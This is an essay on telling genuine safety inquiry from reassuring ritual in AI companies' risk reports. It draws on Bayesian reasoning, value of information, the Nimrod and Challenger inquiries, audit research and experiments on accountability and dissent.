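The most important number for a reassuring report is the chance that an unsafe model would pass. If the inquiry cleared 99% of safe models instead of 95%, a careful reader's estimate that the model is unsafe would barely change, but if it cleared only 5% of unsafe models instead of 20%, that estimate would fall from 2.3% to 0.6%. Companies can easily get this number wrong with a small trial. Suppose 20% of people with only the internet can write a workable plan, and the model doubles this to 40%. With twenty people in each group, the usual significance test would miss the difference about seven times in ten. If the team reported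 "no significant difference" as good news, the reader's estimate would fall only from 10% to about 7.5%. That is close to the figure for the ritual, even though this team would have acted on a bad result.

A real team does not know the numbers in the table, but it can try to estimate them. In the biology trial, for example, it could have a human specialist help a third group of volunteers. If the trial showed no advantage for this group, it would probably also miss the effect of equally good help from a model.

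Some researchers want safety cases to include the probability that their claims are true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that a safety case usually makes a yes-or-no claim, such as that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which leaves the decision-maker unsure how confident to be. A probability would help a developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work. The paper applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks.

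A precise probability can give false assurance, and the method allows for this. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) includes an example based on statistical tests for nuclear applications. An analyst claims, with a stated level of confidence, that a system's probability of failure is below some figure. The analyst then looks for "defeaters", reasons the argument might not hold, and finds that the statistical reasoning has introduced new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, therefore treat probability as one of four perspectives on confidence, another being whether the argument is logically sound. One defeater for the biology trial would be that volunteers who work office hours try less hard than someone who wants a weapon.

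### Whether any result would change the decision

Even an informative report may be useless to the people who asked for it. In decision theory, the value of information is the difference between how well someone can expect to do with the information and without it. If they would take the same action whatever they learned, the information's value is zero.

Suppose the extra safeguards would remove the danger but delay the launch, at a cost of $10 million, while releasing an unsafe model without them would cause $200 million of harm on average. Immediate release is then better only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 5%. With no trial, that chance is 10%, so immediate release has an expected cost of $20 million and the company should accept the delay.

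The inquiry can change the decision. A reassuring result lowers the chance to 2.3%, so the company can reasonably release the model, while an adverse result raises it to 64%, so the company should delay. The expected cost of following the inquiry is $5.25 million, compared with $10 million for delaying without a trial, so the inquiry is worth $4.75 million. A reassuring ritual leaves the chance at 9.6%, which is still too high for immediate release, and an adverse one raises it. Neither result should change the decision, so the ritual is worth nothing. The pass from up to three trials leaves the chance at 5.1%, which is also slightly too high to justify release.

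These calculations assume that the executives act on what they learn. If they would release the model regardless, the expected cost is $20 million with or without the inquiry. A larger sample or better graders would make the report more informative, but it would still have no value for this decision.

The answer also depends on who bears the harm. If the company expected to pay only $50 million of the $200 million, it would release the model at any risk below 20%. It would therefore release the model at the ritual's 9.6%, even though the public would be better off with the delay.

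An assessment that has no value for one decision may be valuable for another. Bowman and colleagues' pilot report, for example, was valuable for decisions about how Anthropic trains its models. It therefore helps to ask which decision a report is for and what result would have changed that decision.

### Signs that a reader can check

Outsiders can rarely learn what the executives would have done, but the two kinds of assessment should leave different records over time. With the invented numbers above, an inquiry gives an adverse result for 12.5% of models and a ritual for 1.4%. If a reader starts out thinking the two equally likely, one reassuring report should raise the chance of ritual only to 53%. Ten in a row, about different models with the same prior risk, should raise it to 77%. If the first report is adverse, the chance of genuine inquiry rises to 90%. A long run of good news is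 therefore a reason for some suspicion, though a company with safe models would also produce one.

Adverse findings that altered a plan are therefore the most useful sign, because a company loses almost nothing by publishing a worrying paragraph but loses money by postponing a launch or restricting a product. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5 for vetted partners and sell a version with more safeguards is evidence of this kind. This evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew what the company had intended before the tests.

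One sign that a reassuring report carries information is that the company stated in advance which results would count as a failure. A reader can check this even when the news is good. Before the trial, the biology team could write down what gap between the two groups would count as a failure and what the company would do about it. This would make it harder for the team to dismiss a bad result afterwards by deciding that written plans are a poor guide to laboratory work. Dating the document before the trial isn't enough, because the team could choose a threshold that it knows the model will not reach. The team also needs to list every trial it ran, so that a reader can tell whether the model passed on the first attempt or the third.

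Errors found by the authors suggest that somebody kept checking after the conclusion was written down. People who need only a finished document have little reason to recheck a calculation that supports it. The evidence is stronger when the team reports an error that weakens its own case, such as having graded some dangerous plans too leniently. A corrected spelling or a figure that nobody relied on is much weaker evidence. Errors that outsiders find may show only that the authors did not look.

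None of these signs is conclusive. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a biological test secret, and a model may be so weak that no reasonable test would produce an adverse finding. Companies can also learn what readers look for and supply it, for example by including one small failure in every report. Signs that take a company time or reduce its revenue are harder to imitate, so they deserve more weight.

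### When every report looks like theatre

A critic can dismiss any report as theatre. The critic can say that the company needed a reassuring report for the launch, that an alarming one advertises how powerful the model is, or that the company delayed the launch to look responsible. Each of these suspicions may be right in a particular case, but a critic who has one ready for every outcome is no longer testing whether the report is theatre.

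The calculation for reports applies to critics too. Someone who calls 99% of ritual reports theatre, but also 95% of genuine inquiries, tells listeners almost nothing about whether a particular report is genuine. A fair test is one that a report can pass, so critics should say beforehand what evidence would change their minds, such as dated minutes showing that the executives agreed to delay the launch if the gap between the groups exceeded a certain size.

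Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, suggest how to conduct this argument about safety cases in general. They think the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor and that confirmation bias is a credible criticism. But they think it extremely unlikely that writing a safety case has no effect, since it at least takes money that might have gone to other safety work. They want researchers to compare several rival theories of what safety cases do, including some quite negative ones, and see which best fits the observations. For the biology chapter, the rival theories would be that it is a ritual and that it is an inquiry. If it is a ritual, early drafts should already contain the conclusion, and awkward results should lead to new interpretations rather than new plans. If it is an inquiry, the conclusion should change at least sometimes when the results do. Evidence of bias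 would not show which theory is right, because if Hobbs is right, nearly every safety case has some bias.

A correct conclusion, which defenders of a report may cite, is weaker evidence of genuine inquiry than it seems. In the invented example, nine models in ten are safe, so the ritual is right about 90% of the time. The inquiry is right about 94% of the time. Telling the two apart by their accuracy would take a great many models, and the difference lies almost entirely in the unsafe models, where a mistake does the most harm. A conclusion can also be sound even when the published evidence for it is inadequate, as METR once found when it reviewed an Anthropic report.

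Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022), in *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested*, call a belief "safe" if, roughly, the person could not easily have held it falsely. They argue that safety and sensitivity, which philosophers typically treat as rivals, work together and are both valuable. Suppose the imaginary company also makes a tiny model that corrects spelling. Its staff could hardly be wrong in believing that this model can't help anyone build a weapon, even if their assessment of it is pure ritual. The same ritual would leave them with the same belief about a much more capable model, and they could easily be wrong about that one.

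A wrong conclusion does not prove that the assessment was a ritual, either. The inquiry in the example clears one unsafe model in five, so an honest team that had agreed to delay after a bad result could still clear an unsafe model by bad luck. To judge that team fairly after an accident, an investigator would need to know what it tested, what it found and what it was prepared to do.

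## What accident inquiries and audit studies found in other industries

After a serious accident, investigators usually collect the files and interview the people who wrote them, so inquiries in several industries have reconstructed what an assessment team did. Researchers have also studied safety audits and error reports in organisations that had no disaster. Together, these inquiries and studies show in fairly good detail how assessments fail, but they provide much weaker evidence of how often those failures lead to harm.

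### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led the official review. He published it in October 2009 with 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

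In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) traced the Nimrod fire back over several decades. From the 1960s, poor design and later modifications left fuel where it could reach pipes at 400 degrees. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s alarmed nobody. From the late 1990s the air force used the ageing aircraft heavily and kept postponing its retirement, while the Ministry of Defence went through budget cuts and a reorganisation. In November 2004 a duct ruptured in another Nimrod. The review called this a missed "wake up call", as quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

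When the duct ruptured, the Nimrod's safety case was still in preparation. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for every type of military aircraft, to identify potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. In his speech, Haddon-Cave said the ministry had outsourced the work entirely to the original manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. But according to the summary of his review, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, a team at the ministry carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Since the ministry's own staff did part of the work, outsourcing alone doesn't explain the failure.

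Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The ministry accepted it as complete during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire started, even though fuel and great heat were obviously close together there. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page on *The Nimrod Review*.

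The unresolved 40% is the most revealing detail, because it shows that people accepted unfinished work as finished. Unresolved risks are not a fault in themselves, and a document that lists them honestly may be more useful than one that claims there are none. Someone at the presentation could have asked which unresolved risks might destroy an aircraft, but apparently had little reason to. The review found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption made the safety case a formality, so gaps in it would not change anyone's mind about the aircraft.

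### Five ways a safety case goes wrong

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings he had found in military safety cases generally. He also recommended the article *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), in which Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, described seven traps. The two lists overlap a good deal, and the table groups their contents by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Haddon-Cave's shortcomings | Kelly's traps |
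|---|---|---|
| The authors start from the conclusion | They write only to comply, and tend to give the answer the customer wants; they argue that the aircraft is safe instead of asking why it might not be | The "apologetic" case, which excuses faults to avoid a redesign; the "approximation to the truth", which leaves out the rough edges |
| The document becomes the product | Excessive length; cost out of proportion to the risk; nobody uses the document afterwards | The document-centric view; routine cases full of detail but without a compelling argument; "shelf-ware" |
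| The people who could correct it are missing | Routine outsourcing; little or no input from operators and maintainers; audits of process rather than substance | Too few people with the skill to challenge the argument |
| Readers cannot find the main danger | Obscure language; as much attention to minor hazards as to catastrophic ones | The illusion of pictures, when complex diagrams make people overconfident |
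| The case describes the wrong machine | Searches through design paperwork from decades ago; no account of ageing | |

The first mechanism comes closest to a ritual assessment. Kelly's example of an apologetic case is the argument that something "doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..." The head of the imaginary biology team would be arguing this way if she wrote that the model helps novices but their mistakes would still stop them. She might be right, but the claim about their mistakes would need checking.

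Kelly considered the document-centric view the biggest of the seven traps. Haddon-Cave found that it also had commercial motives, since a very long report helped consultants justify their invoices and had what people called a "thud factor". In some consultancies, secretaries had prepared the safety cases. A long document also makes the fourth mechanism worse, because a reader with one afternoon may never reach the page about fuel and hot pipes.

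Diagrams can cause the same problem. Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a main claim into smaller claims and links each to its evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen such diagrams that were yards long. He warned that because the main claim is normally that the system is safe, people begin with the answer and may then choose the logic to fit it. Even Kelly, who helped develop the notation, thought that nobody could judge an argument by the number of boxes or colours in its diagram.

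Similar criticisms had come up years earlier in the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, in which two trains collided in London and 31 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge in charge, saw a tendency for railway safety cases to become bureaucratic, and heard that operators relied too much on consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations. An assistant chief inspector of railways testified that using consultants to write them was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Senior executives told Cullen they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

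Cullen's reports began to appear in 2001, the year work started on the Nimrod safety case. Within four years the ministry and its contractors had made most of the same mistakes. Publishing a good account of these faults does not seem to be enough to prevent them, at least in another industry.

Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He called them "invaluable" when used properly, because they provide a structure for working out what could go wrong and what to do about it. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" to make clear that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He summed up his criteria for them in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He said that front-line operators and maintainers should have a major role in writing them, and that the services or their regulator should do the work in-house.

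Haddon-Cave also agreed with Kelly and another York engineer, John McDermid, that no system is absolutely safe. They thought the people writing a risk case should argue that particular risks are under control and point out where more work is needed. Senior managers can then decide which risks to accept and where to spend money, which they could not easily do with a general statement that an aircraft is safe. These recommendations are sensible, but they rest on the judgement of an experienced investigator and the experts he consulted, not on a trial showing that short risk cases written in-house prevent more accidents than long, outsourced ones.

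### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Haddon-Cave said the Nimrod's fuel leaks had become an example of "the normalization of deviance". The phrase comes from Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On that cold morning, two rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

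Vaughan went through NASA's records from the years before the accident and concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules. This was more worrying than the usual explanation, that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. When engineers first found such damage, after a flight in 1981, they investigated it, calculated that the joint had a margin of safety, noted that the second ring would act as a backup, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They found more damage after later flights and each time compared it with what they had already accepted, so by 1985 a result that would have been shocking in 1981 was only a little worse than the last one.

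On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting. The coldest previous launch had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast was for temperatures below freezing. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Morton Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Some of those involved later said they had felt pressure to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that a launch was safe.

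The engineers' evidence that evening was also weaker than it could have been, because they concentrated on the flights with damaged rings. Among those flights, the damage did not seem to depend much on temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. It found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but only three cases in twenty warmer flights. The people in the discussion had the information to make this comparison but had not made it.

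Vaughan called one cause of such failures "structural secrecy". She meant that an organisation's structure, its routines and its relations with regulators can keep people from understanding a situation even when nobody is hiding anything. At NASA, each higher level of management received a shorter version of the engineers' work, with fewer of their doubts.

The biology team could drift in the same way if it compared each new model only with the last one, which the company released without any known harm. It can guard against this by also comparing each model with the expectations it first wrote down. But engineers in every industry routinely accept small anomalies, and they are usually right to do so. Investigators can much more easily call this "deviance" once they know which anomaly led to an explosion.

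### Audits where nothing has exploded

Ben Hutchinson, who wrote about enabling devices with two colleagues, wanted to know whether false assurance is also common in everyday work. In an interview with Kell in *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, he illustrated the problem with the gas control plan at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where 29 men died after an explosion in 2010. The plan's writers claimed to follow the best international standards and listed sensible controls, but in practice the plan could not achieve what it was meant to. A manager who knew the mine had such a plan might have worried less about gas.

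In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions, or changes that auditors had requested, in internal audit reports from one large, complex organisation. They found only a weak connection between the audits and physical improvements in safety, according to the notes to an episode of The Safety of Work, a podcast on which Hutchinson discussed the paper.

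Hutchinson explained to Kell that even when the auditors were supposed to examine the most serious hazards, they almost never dealt with the hazard directly. If a moving vehicle might crush somebody, they examined the vehicle management plan but did not look at how people and vehicles moved around the site. If somebody might fall, they checked the permit for working at heights. They were good at establishing that a plan existed and that somebody had signed it recently. Kell had noticed the same thing as a chief executive in construction. Staff at one site proudly showed him their safety folders while, just outside, the edge of a raised deck had no handrail.

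The auditors knew about some of these problems. In later interviews they told Hutchinson that sites put on a performance for their visits, tidying up beforehand and, in some places, stopping work altogether. The auditors often had only two days at a site and felt they had to accept a document that technically met the requirement. Auditors in this position may well report honestly on conditions that are rarely present on other days.

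*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined 44 reports on major accidents. The researchers collected the investigators' statements about what audits should have done and sorted the failures into four groups. In the first three, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, failed to get known problems dealt with in time, or left people confused about the audit's purpose and scope. In the fourth, they concentrated on paperwork instead of critical hazards, or missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance. The researchers call this last fault "failing silently". It is the most misleading, because managers come away from the audit more confident than before.

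Some earlier work points the same way. Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, studied audits of health and safety management in South Australia. They began with the known ways in which any audit can fail, such as honest mistakes, fraud, and financial or personal ties between auditor and client. They then added five more:

- workers take little part in the audit;
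- people produce paperwork for the sake of the audit;
- the score becomes the goal;
- people are confused about the criteria;
- auditors lack independence or skill.

Blewett and O'Keeffe concluded that these audits had become a ritual and that preparing for them distracted organisations from making work safer. An organisation that makes a high audit score its goal behaves like the development charity that made a high count of beneficiaries its goal.

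Paperwork can also cause harm by taking up time. Provan and Rae (2020), in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, told Australian safety inspectors about supervisors who once spent the whole day with their teams and now spent half of it preparing documents for the next day. They had also come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Their clearest example is the "Take 5", a short pause for workers to think about the risks of a job before they begin. Once an employer requires a written record, an apprentice may sit in the truck and fill in the form while everyone else sets up the job. The others then initial it, and the employer has a complete set of forms even though the workers never discussed the risks.

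There is also some evidence that audits help. Gelderen and colleagues (2017) reported that hospital boards considered their internal audits effective and said the audits helped them identify patient safety problems and change hospital policy. Auditors who visited wards and interviewed staff also picked up "soft signals", such as poor cooperation between teams, but these did not appear in the written reports. The study measured the boards' opinion of the audits, and a board that had received false assurance would presumably think well of its audits too. Hutchinson himself told Kell that audits probably do more good than harm overall. He suggests asking executives what they think an audit does. If they think it tests whether the safety system works, someone should check whether the audit does test that.

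### Problem-sensing and comfort-seeking

Researchers who studied the culture of the English National Health Service found that organisations differed in how much they wanted to know about their own weaknesses. Dixon-Woods and Martin, in *Organisational culture*, describe a range from problem-sensing to comfort-seeking. Problem-sensing managers look for weaknesses, use several kinds of evidence and are cautious about congratulating themselves. Comfort-seeking managers look for reassurance, trust their data too much and avoid information that might disturb them.

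The leaders of Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that became the subject of a public inquiry, were comfort-seeking. They believed the trust was meeting its standards despite many internal signs that it was not. The trust neglected more than 900 incident reports from staff about understaffing and other safety concerns. Experienced doctors and nurses came under pressure to get patients through the emergency department on time, or to make it look as though they had. The problems eventually came to light because a few people, including patients' groups, refused to give up.

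A later investigation into maternity care in East Kent found that the hospital trust was reassured by the fact that the great majority of births ended without harm to mother or baby. Most births end well even in a poor maternity unit, so this was very weak evidence of good care. An AI company could make the same mistake by citing the fact that nearly all its customers use a model harmlessly as evidence that the model is safe.

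Managers who want to find problems need more than the figures they are required to collect. Dixon-Woods and Martin suggest unannounced visits, shadowing staff, briefly swapping jobs and sending in "mystery shoppers". The people closest to patients often have concerns too vague to put in an incident report, and these may be the earliest warnings of a disaster. But Dixon-Woods and Martin warn against mistaking activity for action. A visit from a senior manager who listens politely and changes nothing can make staff less willing to speak next time. *Culture follows structure*, from England's health safety investigation body (HSSIB), similarly argues that silence in badly organised workplaces is a rational response to the environment and not a failure of values.

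Amy Edmondson's *Learning From Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) shows why a low number of reported problems can mislead. She compared survey data on leadership and teamwork with counts of drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units with more supportive nurse managers and better working relationships had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors. The rates differed about tenfold between units.

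Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes, not that they made more of them. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, then observed the units and interviewed staff. He found that the units differed greatly in how openly people discussed mistakes, and that the more open units generally had higher error counts. In the less open units, nurses expected blame, so they had good reason to keep quiet.

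Edmondson studied only eight units and could not measure the errors that nobody detected. A busy unit with very sick patients might also have had both a strong manager and more real mistakes. But her explanation fits the observations well, and it is a reason not to rank AI companies by the number of faults they disclose. Openness alone is not enough, though. Staff at Mid Staffordshire filed hundreds of reports, but nobody with power acted on them.

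### What the evidence can and cannot support

Inquiries produce unusually good evidence about a single accident. Investigators can read the drafts, compare what people knew with what they signed, and trace a hazard from design to accident. For the Nimrod, the evidence is fairly convincing that a competent safety case would have given the ministry its best chance to find the fault. But that evidence doesn't show how often poor safety cases lead to accidents.

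If investigators found a poor safety case behind nine out of ten accidents, but nine out of ten organisations without accidents also had poor safety cases, the quality of the safety case would not predict accidents. Haddon-Cave's findings raise this difficulty. He thought the twelve shortcomings he identified were common in military safety cases, yet most of the equipment those safety cases covered had not had such an accident. To find out how much the shortcomings matter, somebody would need to compare safety cases for similar equipment with different accident records. Inquiries aren't set up to do this because they start from an accident.

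Hindsight is the other weakness. Once investigators know that fuel reached a hot pipe, every earlier leak seems like a warning. The people at the time had hundreds of other problems to consider, and nearly all came to nothing. Dekker (2002) urged investigators to work out why people's actions and judgements made sense to them at the time, instead of judging them with hindsight. Vaughan's study is convincing largely because she did this. Hutchinson and colleagues' analysis of 44 accident reports is more exposed to the problem, because they collected investigators' opinions about what a better audit could have achieved. Hutchinson had also searched thousands of accident reports and found that very few discussed audits. He could not tell whether audits had played no part in the other accidents or whether the investigators had never asked about them.

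Audit studies avoid some of this because they don't start with a disaster, but they rarely measure harm. Researchers who count corrective actions can show that auditors concentrate on documents, but not that workers are more likely to be injured as a result. Correcting a document may sometimes prevent an injury. *Twice as likely to die* (Wassenaar, 2024) found that New Zealand's rate of deaths at work between 2016 and 2022 was on average twice Australia's and seven times Britain's, although New Zealand had based its law on theirs. Wassenaar suggests that weak auditing may be one reason, but acknowledges that nobody has established the link. The countries differ in many other ways, including how many people work in dangerous industries.

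Inquiries and studies in several industries provide strong evidence that capable people have produced safety documents that did not deal with the main danger, and they describe similar ways this happened. How much harm this causes, and how much a particular reform would prevent, is mostly unknown.

These findings are even less certain when applied to frontier AI. Engineers can use aviation's long accident record to estimate how often certain parts fail and to discover which past assessments were wrong. AI has had incidents, but no catastrophe of the kind that risk reports mainly cover, so companies can't check their estimates against a record of such events. Newer models can also do things that their predecessors could not.

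Operators' experience is also harder to use for AI models. Ground crews at Kinloss had worked on the same aircraft for years and could have told the people preparing the safety case about leaks, but nobody has years of experience with a new model. The nearest equivalent is probably the staff who use it internally before release, who may notice odd behaviour that the planned tests miss. The Nimrod safety case described the aircraft as it had been when new. An AI company is more likely to make the opposite mistake and describe its new model with arguments it wrote for the old one.

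Haddon-Cave's advice to bring the work in-house also needs care when applied to frontier AI companies. He objected to consultants who had never seen the aircraft and knew little about it in practice. These companies already write most of their own assessments. The employees who write them know the models well, but they work for a company that loses money if the launch is late. The air force had reasons to keep the Nimrod flying, but its own crews were on board, and Haddon-Cave expected front-line staff to take a personal interest in getting the answer right. Most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm have no part in writing or reading the assessment.

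Some AI risks differ from a fuel leak because they involve people who deliberately look for weaknesses. Somebody who wants a weapon will keep trying different requests until one works, so a safeguard that stops 99% of ordinary attempts may give much less protection than a component that works 99% of the time. But AI companies have one large advantage over aircraft engineers, which is that they can run a model through thousands of simulated attacks without destroying it. The air force could not keep setting fire to Nimrods to find out which bays would burn.

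## What experiments show about dissent, accountability and paid reviewers

Experimenters can test on a small scale what nobody can test for a past decision, such as whether a more sceptical person in the room would have changed the outcome of the meeting at which the Ministry of Defence accepted the Nimrod safety case. They randomly assign people or firms to different conditions, so a clear difference in the results probably comes from whatever the experimenters changed. They usually give up some realism, because many participants are students making decisions that will never affect them.

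### Before and after taking a position

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that people may have to justify their views to someone. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition fees and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered in confidence. Others expected to defend their answers in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose politics they did not know. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and half afterwards.

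Two coders then rated the thoughts from 1 to 7 for how far the writer recognised different sides of an issue and connected them.

| Whom participants expected to face | Average rating, thoughts written before taking a position | Average rating, thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

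People who expected to face a stranger with unknown views wrote the most balanced thoughts, provided they had not yet taken a position. They seem to have prepared for objections from any direction. Once people had taken a position, the same expectation made their thoughts more one-sided than those of people whose answers were confidential. Taking a position did not have this effect by itself, since the small difference in the first row could easily be chance.

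Participants who knew their audience's politics tended to shift their own positions towards the audience's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was the most liberal, participants averaged 5.49 if they expected a liberal, 4.37 if they expected a conservative and 4.80 if they expected nobody. This shift happened only when people wrote down their thoughts first, which suggests that they persuaded themselves of the audience's view while preparing for the conversation.

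These results suggest that the head of the imaginary biology team will think most critically if, before she drafts a conclusion, she expects questions from someone whose opinion she can't guess. If she answers only to executives whose preferred launch date she knows, she may drift towards their view without noticing. A review that starts after she has circulated a conclusion may mainly improve her defence of it.

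However, the setting was very different from a company's, since participants had five minutes per issue and no career at stake. Even the most thoughtful group averaged only about 2 out of 7, so "more critical" often meant little more than mentioning a second consideration. The ratings also did not measure accuracy, and a specialist who sees many sides of a question can still get it wrong.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also want accuracy, be reasonably well informed, care more about how people reached a judgement than about which one they reached, and have a legitimate reason to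 ask. Executives waiting to launch a model would rarely meet all these conditions. In an interview with the journalist Beck (2017), Tetlock also described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and snap back when the audience has gone. A specialist who signs a reassuring chapter but voices her doubts privately may have done this.

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and found that accountability had many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour. But 73% of the studies used student samples, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals, according to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*. That paper describes three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether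 the findings hold for people who make judgements for a living.

Participants in these experiments read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semi-public organisation and judged how likely it was that its chief executive had mismanaged it. Accountability made no difference to 86 students or to 77 professional regulators, apparently because many had missed or disregarded the notice that somebody would assess their judgement. The researchers then told some of a third group, 85 judges and other legal professionals, that they would have to explain themselves in person to colleagues and professors. These participants recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer errors, but they were no better at weighing the two sides.

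This is a partial replication at best. Participants' memory and care improved, but the measure closest to Tetlock and colleagues' ratings did not change. The improvement also appeared only after the researchers had strengthened the treatment, so it is weaker evidence than a success at the first attempt, though participants' comments support the researchers' explanation. For a company, the two failures may be as informative as the success. Busy specialists might ignore a sentence in a safety framework saying that someone may review an assessment, but respond to an appointment with a named reviewer.

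Accountability can also lead professionals to favour information that is acceptable to the people they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* reports this effect in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with real staff from several advertising agencies. Being accountable did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information.

One response is to judge people on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. An AI company would have little choice but to do this, since it may never learn whether a particular judgement was right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour this approach but also notes blind spots. One danger is that people put their effort into whatever leaves a record, as Power found in auditing.

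### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A company worried about too much agreement in its biology team might ask someone to argue against the draft. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent would work as well as real disagreement, and described two experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, people in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed compensation for an injured person by computer. All of them favoured a low amount. The messages they saw were pre-written, and in some groups one "member" argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this was the member's own opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical in both cases.

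Participants who believed they faced a real dissenter afterwards listed more ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held. The exercise seems to have made them more sure of themselves, which is the opposite of what a company would want.

The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if the group knew she believed her own argument. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter, and participants then proposed solutions. Only the authentic dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference, including the one known to agree with her assigned argument. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they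 cannot change that person's mind. The article does not report effect sizes, and neither experiment tested whether people made better decisions.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) later studied real rather than scripted disagreement in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, putting 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less prone to look mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Appointing a devil's advocate was less effective at preventing this. Groups may still need help to make use of disagreement. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues tested 12 groups of four students in each of four conditions. Dissent led groups to distinguish more perspectives, but it was going back over the discussion step by step that helped them connect those perspectives.

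Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. A company with no dissenters might therefore still gain something by appointing a critic.

Nemeth mentions red teaming as an attempt to improve on the devil's advocate and says that such role-playing often lacks authenticity. This criticism applies only partly to the red teams that test AI models. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous substance, the transcript is evidence whether or not the tester was sincere. Sincerity matters more afterwards, when colleagues argue about whether the transcript shows a serious danger. In the imaginary company, the grader who thinks a patient user could correct the mistakes is a real dissenter. If the company had a colleague present her argument at the meeting instead, it would probably lose much of the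 benefit of her dissent, even if the colleague presented the argument perfectly.

### Near misses

At NASA, each flight that returned safely with damaged rings made the next one easier to accept. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this reasoning in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in failure but, through good luck, did not. Participants, including NASA staff and students, evaluated the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one who failed.

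In another task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk than those who did not. They treated the near misses as a sign that the danger was tolerable, even though they had good reason to see them as luck.

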